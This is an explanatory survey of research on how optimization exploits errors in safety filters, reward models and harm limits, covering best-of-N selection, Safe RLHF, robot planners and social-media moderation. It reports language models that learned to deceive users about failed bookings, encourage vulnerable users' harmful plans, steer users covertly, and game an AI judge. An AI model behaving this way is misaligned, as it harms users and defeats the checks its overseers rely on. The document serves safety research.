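A system can exploit errors in a harm measure even without further training. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common way to get better answers from a trained language model. The system samples N answers to the same prompt, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. If the safety model rejects all N, the system returns nothing.

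Researchers call the version without a safety model best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that developers also use it widely while training leading models. With the filter, the limit applies to each answer separately, so there is no average allowance to use up. The method of Chittepu and colleagues does have such an allowance, because it limits the expected harm score.

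Safety hacking means that the returned answer is a false acceptance. Returning nothing doesn't count.

### Contamination and amplification

For the system to return a harmful answer, the safety model must accept some harmful answers, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination, and the system must then choose one of them. If it chose at random from the accepted answers, its chance of returning a harmful one would be about equal to the share of harmful answers among them, however many it sampled. Ranking the accepted answers by reward can make the system return harmful ones much more often, an effect called amplification.

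Suppose 2% of a chat assistant's accepted answers are harmful, and most of the harmful ones are clingy. If the reward model scores clingy answers slightly higher, the system will return a harmful answer more than 2% of the time, and the rate will tend to rise with N.

Wachi and colleagues derive bounds on this rate for any N, using any reward score as a threshold, say 8. If at least one accepted harmful answer scores above 8 and no accepted safe answer does, the system returns a harmful answer, so the probability of this event is a lower bound on the rate. If at least one accepted safe answer scores above 8 and no accepted harmful answer does, the system returns a safe answer, so one minus the probability of this event is an upper bound.

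For example, suppose that one sample in 100 is harmful, accepted and scores above 8, and one in 1,000 is safe, accepted and scores above 8. With 100 samples, the probability of safety hacking is between 0.57 and 0.96. Thresholds other than 8 give different bounds, and the tightest lower and upper bounds apply.

The calculation is simpler if the harmful answers that pass the safety model always outscore the safe ones. Suppose that 1% of samples are harmful and pass. The system then returns a harmful answer whenever at least one of its N samples is of this kind, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This probability is 0.01 for a single sample, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99 for 500, even though the safety model's error rate per answer stays the same.

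### When safety hacking becomes certain

Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if a rising sequence of score thresholds separates harmful answers from safe ones. Above these thresholds, the expected number of accepted safe answers must shrink toward zero while the expected number of accepted harmful answers grows without limit. This can happen even if the harmful answers don't outscore every possible safe answer.

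This can happen if the reward model's errors vary more for harmful answers than for safe ones. With normally distributed errors, the largest error among N answers grows roughly as the standard deviation times the square root of log N. If the true rewards are bounded, the highest-scoring answer eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation as N grows, even if answers from that group are very rare. If the errors vary more for harmful answers on a tenth of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least 10%.

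The system can return a harmful answer even when both models' average errors are tiny. The proof uses a system with two possible answers, a safe one and a harmful one that it samples with probability ε. The safety model scores the harmful answer exactly at the cutoff, so it passes, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. Both models score the safe answer correctly. Their root-mean-square errors are therefore proportional to √ε and vanish as ε goes to zero, but the system still returns the harmful answer whenever it samples it. If ε is one in 10,000, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning it.

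Better models still help, because the result applies only if N grows in proportion to 1/ε. With 256 samples, the same system would return the harmful answer only about 2.5% of the time. A developer who reduces false acceptances tenfold can draw about ten times as many samples at the same risk.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a toy problem in which the safety model accepts 40% of samples (39% safe and 1% harmful) and correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for harmful ones. When at least one answer passed the safety model, the system returned a harmful one 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

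At N = 8,192 the system has about 3,200 safe answers to choose from and about 82 harmful ones. But the best safe answer scores only about 1.5, while the best harmful one scores about 2.6. When the researchers gave both groups the smaller errors, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32, and drawing more samples did no damage.

The harmful answers in this problem have a safety score of 0.90, well above the cutoff of 0.80. The system ranks accepted answers by reward alone, so how far they are above the cutoff doesn't affect which one it selects. Safety hacking is evidence that optimization exploits errors in a harm measure, but the selected answers need not be near the limit.

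### The experiment with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated 256 answers to each. An answer was accepted if Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, gave it at least a 0.95 probability of being safe. The reward model was Beaver, from the *Safe RLHF* project. The classifier from the HarmBench collection classified the accepted answers as harmful or harmless.

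Among cases in which at least one answer passed, the system returned a harmful answer 9.1% of the time at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256. Beaver's scores for the returned answers rose with N, but another language model, which rated answers for both safety and usefulness, gave them lower ratings as N grew.

These rates come from prompts chosen to cause trouble, so they would be much lower in ordinary use. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its judgments as ground truth. Some of the apparent safety hacking may be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers over harmless answers.

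The system can return a harmful answer for two reasons. Sometimes no safe answer passes the filter. This became rarer with more samples and accounted for only 1.6 percentage points at N = 256. The other 11.7 points came from cases where the best harmful answer outscored every safe one. The increase therefore came from the reward ranking, as the theory predicts.

In a repeat of the experiment with a different filter, ShieldGemma, safety hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. This is weaker evidence of an increase because the standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, though both figures came from the same prompts. At N = 256, both safe and harmful answers passed the filter for about 39% of prompts, and a harmful one was chosen in 35% of those cases. For most prompts, no harmful answer among the 256 passed, which limits how far the rate can rise. In the toy problem, by contrast, every prompt can produce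 a harmful answer that passes.

### A reward model that reversed the result

Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the answers, Llama Guard decisions and judgments of harm the same. Safety hacking now fell as N grew.

| How a harmful answer won | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
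| It outscored every safe answer | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The contamination was identical in both cases, so the difference comes from how the two models ranked the accepted answers. Harmful answers were overrepresented among those Beaver scored highest, while safe answers reached the higher scores with Skywork.

How the models were trained suggests why. In *Safe RLHF*, people ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Beaver learned only from the helpfulness rankings. In the paper's example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the answer that goes along with the request counts as more helpful, even though the refusal is less harmful. A separate cost model was supposed to account for harm. Most of the prompts in the experiment also ask for something harmful, so a safe answer is often a refusal, which a model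 trained like Beaver would tend to score low.

Skywork learned from a much broader collection of human and AI judgments about which of two answers is better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that this version scored 96.7 out of 100 on the safety part of one standard test. On another, it picked the more harmless answer in 82.8% of comparisons. Skywork probably worked partly as a second safety filter in the experiment, but Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two reward models differ in other ways.

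The reversal shows that searching harder behind an imperfect filter does not always make the results more harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no damage, however many answers there are.

The reversal also means that a developer can't judge the risk by testing the safety model alone. The same safety model allowed twice as much safety hacking with one reward model as with the other. Constrained training scores helpfulness and harm separately, which makes the tradeoff explicit, but the reward then gives an accepted answer no extra credit for being safer. Like Beaver, an engagement score gives no such credit, so whether it would favor harmful answers depends on whether they hold people's attention better than the safe alternatives.

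Skywork's advantage may not last beyond N = 256, where the experiment stopped. With many more samples, a rare group of harmful answers with very high scores could still make up most of the answers chosen.

### Coverage control

A system can limit amplification by not always returning the top-scoring answer. Wachi and colleagues measure how selective a system is by comparing it with a random choice among the accepted answers. For each answer, they divide the probability that the system returns it by its probability under the random choice. The average of this ratio over the answers that the system returns is the coverage coefficient, *C*. It is 1 for the random choice itself, and 256 for a system that always returns the same one of 256 equally likely answers. Keeping *C* low is coverage control. If κ is the harmful share of accepted answers, they prove that

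> |rate of safety hacking − κ| ≤ √((*C* − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 2% and *C* at 2, the rate can't exceed 16%, whatever N is. With *C* at 1, the rate is exactly 2%. Coverage control can't detect the harmful answers that passed the filter, so it doesn't reduce contamination.

The method first clips extreme reward scores. It then sets a reward cutoff and randomly picks one of the accepted answers above it, with each answer's probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff. The setting β determines how close this comes to a purely random choice.

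The idea comes from Huang and colleagues, who studied selection without a safety filter. They proved that when the reward model is imperfect, best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point, whereas a method of this kind doesn't. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the problem, in which true reward rises and then collapses while the learned score keeps going up.

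In the toy problem, with β at 1, coverage control kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, while the guarantee would have allowed about 34%. With β at 0.02, which is close to always picking the top-scoring answer, the rate reached 15% at N = 8,192.

With Beaver, coverage control kept the rate of safety hacking closer to that of a random choice. With Skywork, it did worse than plain selection, with a rate of 8.7% at N = 256 compared with 6.8%. The answers Skywork scored highest were safer than the rest, so choosing the top one less often meant returning more harmful answers. Coverage control protects against a reward model that scores harmful answers highly, but it makes the results somewhat less safe if the reward model scores safe answers highly. A developer who doesn't know which kind of reward model they have may still want that protection.

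### A test with robots

Nobody seems to have repeated the language-model experiment yet. The closest thing to a replication is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulated robots. A control model proposes N short sequences of movements, and a checker predicts what each would do. The researchers deliberately put errors into the checker, for example by adding noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. They then compared its predictions with the accurate simulator's results, so they didn't have to rely on a second imperfect judge.

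One analysis kept only the movements that the checker predicted to be safe and took the one with the best task score. The number of decisions at which this movement was unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase could instead come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With five candidates, the count leaves out 268 decisions at which no movement was predicted to be safe. With 75 candidates, at least one movement was always predicted to be safe, so the count includes decisions that may have been harder.

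That objection doesn't apply to their tests of two other errors, in which the checker's simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. The number of decisions hardly changed as N grew, but the number of unsafe movements the checker missed rose from 17 to 50 with the weak response and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. The robot weighed predicted safety against progress instead of filtering, but a filter would have picked the same movement at each of these decisions.

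More search still made the robot slightly safer overall. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. The checker has no influence when there is only one candidate, so even a faulty checker was better than none. A perfect checker would have reduced violations to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit of searching.

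Khattar and colleagues also tried picking answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, which is similar to coverage control. At the best setting for each of the two arm errors, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% for one and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the other. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

### Search that adapts to the scores

The theory of Wachi and colleagues assumes that the N answers are independent. Many systems instead search adaptively, using the scores of early attempts to decide what to try next, for example by revising the best draft. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this would amplify a filter's errors more, because it steers later attempts toward high scores, but they have no results on it. The available experiments on adaptive search don't involve a safety filter.

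In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied simulated robots that plan by searching for actions with a high learned score. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the score was learned from a person's comparisons of pairs of video clips. The score agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. A policy that imitated demonstrations received a true reward of 898 and always opened the drawer. When the robot started from that policy and searched hard for a better score, the true reward fell to 216 and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

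The test accuracy was misleading because it was measured on ordinary clips, not on the planner's proposals, where the score had to be accurate. Another drawer score, trained on artificial labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its correlation with true reward across the planner's proposals was only 0.07.

One of their planners was adaptive in the sense Wachi and colleagues leave open. It sampled plans, kept the best-scoring ones, sampled new plans close to those, and repeated. According to Bakshi and Bose, it was the strongest planner when it could use the true reward, but the most exploited on the arm tasks when it used learned scores. In a plate-sliding task, it earned 68 and never succeeded, while the ordinary planner under hard search earned 436 and the imitating policy earned 1,111.

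They also tested a form of coverage control that sets the strength of the search from the score's measured errors on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. With the true ranking of those pairs, it kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's reward in the drawer and plate tasks. When the person whose labels had trained the score also ranked the pairs, the arm opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. The check couldn't detect errors that the person and the score shared. A developer who uses the same group of raters to train and audit a harm measure could have the same problem.

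Adaptive search can also fail by discarding all the good partial answers early on. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used a learned checker to choose which partial solutions to a math problem a language model should continue. On grade-school problems, when the model produced a single solution, guided search scored over 20 percentage points higher than sampling without guidance. At 32 solutions it scored about 5 points lower, and on harder problems nearly 30 points lower. Most failures in the runs they analyzed occurred because the checker discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. A safety model that screens unfinished answers might likewise discard all the safe ones.

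Adaptation to a judge can also persist beyond a single answer. Wahi describes a system that kept revising its own instructions to satisfy an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favored, but the system became no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual task. The exploit became part of the instructions for every later task, whereas an exploit in best-of-N affects only one answer.

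## Language models trained under a harm limit

Unlike choosing among finished answers, training under a harm limit changes the model itself, so the model can learn to exploit errors in the harm measure routinely. The best-known method is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. As far as the researchers know, *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning.

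### Separate labels for help and harm

Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violations and financial crime. Annotators then compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

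The reward model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, while the cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe labels. The harmlessness comparisons showed which of two answers was more harmful, and the labels set the zero point, so a positive cost score means unsafe and a negative one means safe.

The researchers trained a small open model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. They adjusted the logarithm of the multiplier λ:

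> ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

Under this rule, the multiplier falls when the average cost is below the limit, but it falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. With the first round's step size α of 0.01 and an average cost 10 points below the limit, one update lowers a multiplier of 1 by about 10% but a multiplier of 0.1 by about 1%.

After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. Answers also became more helpful. By the third round the model was already fairly safe, and training mainly raised helpfulness while keeping most answers harmless, as expected under a harm limit. But the paper shows cost only in plots and gives no final average to compare with the limit.

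### Well inside the limit

Peng and colleagues later measured that average. They tested the released first-round model on test prompts, using the cost model from its training. They also used Safe RLHF to train a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a limit of 0. They compared both with their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), and with stepwise alignment, a 2024 method that balances helpfulness and safety with a fixed setting.

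| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca, stepwise alignment | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama, original | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama, stepwise alignment | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
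| Llama, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Both Safe RLHF models ended with average harm far below the limit of 0, which is evidence against the prediction that it will end up at the limit. The models weren't close to the best permitted policy either, since RePO achieved higher reward and lower harm from the same starting points.

The multiplier may explain part of the slack. When Peng and colleagues trained the Llama model with Safe RLHF, they never let the multiplier fall below 1, so a point of cost always counted at least as much as a point of reward. This held even when the model was far inside the limit, so the method worked like a fixed penalty. For the released Alpaca model, training may have stopped before the multiplier had fallen very far. Also, the limit applied to average cost on the training prompts, which may have been different.

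Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tested five harm limits with Llama 3.2 3B. On prompts held back from training, the Safe RLHF models met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded limits of −9 and −12. Models trained with a safety margin met all five. The researchers trained each model only once and reported whether it passed, not its average harm score. A model exactly at its limit would fail this test about half the time, so two failures out of five are consistent with optimization pushing models to the limit. But the same pattern would appear if every Safe RLHF model ended up near −8 regardless of its limit.

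The numbers are also hard to compare with those of Peng and colleagues, because this cost model learned only from comparisons. Its scores would fit the comparisons equally well if 5 were added to all of them, so a score of 0 doesn't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Other successors offer less evidence on this point. The 2026 method of Chittepu and colleagues is designed to put expected harm at the limit whenever the limit binds, but that design isn't evidence of where training ends up. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a very small language model on the Safe RLHF problem, but it reports the combined objective rather than how harm compares with the limit.

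### How other judges rated the answers

GPT-4o rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. Much of this gap may come from differences in the prompts. GPT-4o judged answers to 518 prompts, only 100 of which came from the test set that the cost model scored. Most of the other prompts covered subjects such as hate speech and physical danger.

Before training, the gap was already about 20 percentage points for both models. With Safe RLHF, it grew to 39 points for Alpaca and 31 for Llama. It could have grown because training favored answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, or because the models became safer mainly on prompts like those in their training data. With RePO, which trained against the same cost model, the gap grew by less than four points.

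The two judges also ranked the Alpaca models differently. The cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than stepwise alignment, while GPT-4o rated Safe RLHF less safe. Stepwise alignment learns directly from the comparisons instead of from the cost model's scores. For the Llama models, both judges rated Safe RLHF safer.

In another experiment, Pandit and colleagues had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts, and human experts and two cost models judged the answers. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 answers safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. A rival cost model that Pandit and colleagues had built rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers. It accepted eight harmful ones, compared with 72 for the rival model.

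In this test, most of the Safe RLHF cost model's errors overstated harm, which makes a model less helpful rather than less safe. This result is hard to reconcile with a test by Peng and colleagues, in which the cost model rated 91% of another Safe RLHF model's answers safe. The two tests used different prompts, but the two groups may also have used the cost model differently.

Some of the remaining harmful answers were partial refusals. When the Peking University researchers attacked their own models between rounds, they found replies that refused a request and then gave harmful information anyway, or gave the information and then criticized it. They regard such replies as a halfway stage as models become both more helpful and less harmful. Pandit and colleagues got a reply of this kind when they asked a Safe RLHF model how to launder money through a business. The model called this illegal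 and advised against it, then described moving the money through a series of accounts.

A warning followed by the forbidden answer differs very little from the forbidden answer alone, so it is a nearest unblocked strategy if the cost model scores it as acceptable. But neither *Safe RLHF* nor Pandit and colleagues report the cost scores of these replies, so the replies may just be harmful answers that training hadn't yet removed.

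### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

A limit on the average harm score can become very loose when safe answers score far below zero. Suppose 80% of prompts are ordinary questions, and the answers to them score −10. Answers to the other 20% can then average +40 before the overall average reaches 0. If no answer ever scores above +20, the limit doesn't restrict the dangerous answers. A developer could accidentally loosen the limit by adding more recipe and homework questions to the training prompts.

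Peng and colleagues saw this safety compensation in their Safe RLHF runs on Alpaca. Near the end of training, the cost model still classified about a third of the answers in each batch as unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO.

RePO counts every negative cost as zero and requires

> average of max(cost, 0) = 0

This rule requires an average of zero from numbers that are never negative, so every answer has to be safe according to the cost model. In each round, training rewards all answers for helpfulness and penalizes unsafe ones for their cost. Because no policy can average below zero, the weight on harm can only rise, up to a cap.

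RePO falls short of that requirement, but it does better than Safe RLHF, which uses the average limit. The cost model rated 4% of Alpaca's answers unsafe with RePO and 9% with Safe RLHF. For Llama, the shares were 9% and 23%. GPT-4o still rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers and 31% of the RePO-trained Llama model's answers unsafe.

A limit on each answer still depends on the cost model, but it reduces the damage from some of the model's errors. Suppose the cost model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a score of −10. Under an average limit, that score also offsets another answer's score of +10. Under RePO, the first answer still gets through, but its score can't offset any others.

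In principle, RePO could produce many answers that score just below the cutoff of 0, since its training doesn't reward making a safe answer safer. The average scores of −13.85 and −12.43 suggest that most answers were far from the cutoff, although averages can't rule out a small cluster just below it.

### Training for users' approval

Safe RLHF rewards answers that annotators find helpful. A company could also train an assistant on its users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, in four settings.

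| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants to book a trip or event, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure, mainly by claiming that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes | To leave out the risks |
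| Politics | Asks about a political issue | To agree, even with extreme views |

A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was considering selling medicine from work to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory so that nobody would notice.

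These users all rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, the two kinds of user were equally common and the only clue to which kind a user was came from their favorite color. The model learned to use that clue.

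An average harm limit of 0.10 could easily allow such behavior, since harming all of the vulnerable 2%, at a score of 1 each, would raise average harm by only 0.02. General tests might not reveal the problem either. On tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

The simulations are unrealistic in some ways. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take the harmful action have a good experience and give better ratings. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

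### Removing harmful conversations from training

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training data, as much as three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the general tests.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data using a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the conversations it flagged as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every setting.

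In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, because a traveler will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist but may never find out that the model brought up the weather to cover up an error.

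### An unblocked strategy or a noisy filter?

The model switched from lying to steering. If the filter had missed harmful conversations at random, both should have become rarer in about the same proportion. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted that a booking had failed, and steering avoids that admission just as lying does. This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, and it is the clearest case in these experiments of a policy moving to a behavior close to a forbidden one.

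Without the filter, the model mostly lied, but it had already learned the new strategy of steering some users away from booking. Another tactic was to continue as if the booking tool hadn't failed, for instance by asking for more details. Once the filter removed the lies, steering was among the best-rated tactics left.

The result also depended on the filter's errors. Williams and colleagues had told the filter, GPT-4o-mini, that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error from them was deceptive, but it still missed many attempts at steering. These errors were systematic rather than random, so in this case the filter's flaw amounted to leaving a strategy unblocked. A further test would be to improve the filter until it recognized steering, then see whether the model started asking for unnecessary details instead.

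In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful behavior, and the conversations that passed were far less harmful than the model's typical output. The trained model still produced many openly harmful replies. The filter would have caught these, so they aren't a nearest unblocked strategy. Williams and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to be consistently harmful from borderline cases alone.

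A filter on training data isn't a harm limit in the formal sense. The filter only kept the model from learning from flagged conversations, and nothing in training penalized the model for producing them, except in the version that turned them into negative examples. The filtering experiments therefore can't show whether a policy's average harm would settle at a limit.

### Longer conversations

The harm an engaging assistant does can build up over many turns, but most of these experiments used very short conversations. Safe RLHF works with single replies, and the researchers left longer conversations to future work. In the main experiments of Williams and colleagues, the model wrote one or two replies per conversation. Training over as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase harmful behavior, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective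 as training methods for long conversations improve.

Meta's social chatbots and the models trained with value-guided preference distillation both learned from the behavior of real users, but neither project set a limit on average harm. The safety checks in both could also miss harm that no classifier recognizes and no user complains about. When engagement rises and a model passes every check, as with Meta's strongest chatbot, the gain may be harmless, or it may come from harm the checks missed.

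## Evidence from online platforms and from people obeying rules

Social networks had a version of this problem years before chatbots did. A ranking system fills each person's feed with posts likely to hold their attention, and moderators remove posts that break the rules. The boundary theorem doesn't apply here because the rules limit the harm of each post, not the average harm. But if optimization pushes posts toward the edge of the rules, many popular posts should come close to breaking them.

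### Engagement near the line

In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the company's research on engagement in a note on moderation, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released among its emails. According to the research, people engage more with a post, on average, as it gets close to the line between permitted and forbidden content, "no matter where we draw the lines", even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Zuckerberg wrote that the pattern held for almost every category of content, including revealing photos that weren't quite nudity and offensive posts that weren't quite hate speech.

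He gave no figures for the size of the effect, which has two possible explanations. Engagement may rise with how provocative a post is, so that the most engaging permitted posts are always at the line, wherever Facebook puts it. Or people may be drawn to the line itself, for instance because they enjoy seeing what somebody can get away with. The first explanation is simpler, and it is enough for the argument about optimization.

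Zuckerberg thought stricter rules were sometimes worth considering but wouldn't change the incentive, because creators would still gain by approaching the new line. He proposed using AI systems to detect borderline posts and show each one to fewer people the closer it came to the line. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Closeness to the line | Views without demotion | Distribution kept | Views with demotion |
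|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Moderate | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| Close | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Very close | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Without demotion, a creator gets the most views by posting something very close to the line. If Facebook banned very close posts, the best choice would be a close post, which would then be at the new edge. With demotion, the best choice is a moderate post. Demotion works only if distribution falls faster than engagement rises as posts approach the line. If very close posts kept 80% of their distribution, they would still get 160 views, more than any other kind.

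Demotion therefore works like a penalty that grows as a post gets closer to the line, and it removes the sudden change in incentive there. But a classifier has to judge how close each post is, so demotion favors posts that the classifier places farther from the line than they are. That judgment is hard even for people. Zuckerberg wrote that for some types of content, Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten.

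### Ten times the views

Borderline content on Facebook drew about ten times as many views as content the company had flagged as breaking its rules, according to Newslaundry's *Of borderline content ignored by Facebook, 40% was problematic*. The figure comes from an internal staff memo dated April 15, 2019, which the Indian Express later reported. The views were "viewport views", which count how often a post appears on somebody's screen, as The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook; letting problematic content slip past its radar* explains.

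The tenfold gap is weaker evidence than it looks because neither outlet specifies whether the gap is in total views or views per post. If it is in total views, it may exist only because there are more borderline posts.

Removal also causes part of the gap, because a post gets no more views once Facebook takes it down. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, a 2023 study of Facebook removals, estimated that in a period before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, removal prevented only 21% of the engagement that removed posts would otherwise have received. If removal prevented the same share of views, correcting for it would shrink a tenfold gap to about eightfold. Removal would have to prevent 90% of views to create the whole gap.

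The real effect of removal could be well above 21%, since Facebook's systems catch some posts before anybody sees them. Removal can also work indirectly, because Facebook may limit the reach of accounts that keep breaking the rules, or remove them, while accounts that stay just inside the rules can build a large following. Borderline posts would then get more views partly because the accounts that publish them have more followers.

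In the memo's other comparison, borderline posts got more interaction and wider distribution than benign ones. Removal can't explain this difference, because Facebook leaves both kinds up. This comparison is more relevant to Zuckerberg's statement, but the press accounts give no number for it.

### Ranking systems and creators

Two processes could fill a feed with borderline posts. A ranking system can pick them from existing posts, much as best-of-N picks an answer that has passed a safety filter. Creators can also learn what gets attention and make more of it, which is closer to training because it changes which posts exist.

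Internal Meta documents that a former researcher, Matt Motyl, gave to the BBC provide some evidence for the ranking process. In the BBC's March 2026 report, which MyJoyOnline republished, Meta researchers describe how sensitive posts draw more engagement, especially when they cause outrage. The company's algorithms then treat that engagement as a sign that users want more. In another internal study, researchers warned that Facebook's algorithm gave creators a way to earn higher profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing. The BBC reports no measurement of how many creators responded to this incentive. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain.

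An ordinary experiment on users can't measure how much creators contribute. Suppose a platform demotes borderline posts for a random 1% of users. Those users see fewer such posts, but creators still get nearly all of their usual views and have little reason to change what they publish. To measure how creators respond, the platform would have to demote borderline posts by randomly chosen creators for all users, tell those creators, and track what they publish over the following months.

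Scam advertisers seem to have found gaps in Meta's rules. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The other 77% violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to documents that Jeff Horwitz described for Reuters in 2025 (reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). These included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand. This could be an example of a nearest unblocked strategy, though nobody showed that the scammers had changed tactics because of the rules. The police list may also overrepresent such scams, because those that clearly broke the rules were more likely to have been removed already.

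### What platforms measured and changed

YouTube has reported contrary evidence. It announced in January 2019 that it would recommend borderline videos less, a change affecting under 1% of its content. In the United States, this led to a 70% drop in the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. In a 2021 post, YouTube wrote that it had seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average. Demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

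The company has an interest in this conclusion, and some of its evidence is weak. It points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-earth videos, but YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which may explain the gap. The rise in watch time is better evidence. It can also be consistent with Facebook's finding, because a sensational video may attract more clicks and still make people leave sooner. Where demoting such videos raises the quantity the platform maximizes, pursuing reward doesn't conflict with reducing harm, and a limit on those videos wouldn't bind.

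YouTube also set itself something like an average limit. It wanted borderline videos reached through recommendations to make up less than 0.5% of all views. In 2021 it said their share of consumption was "significantly below 1%", which is too vague to show whether the share settled near the target.

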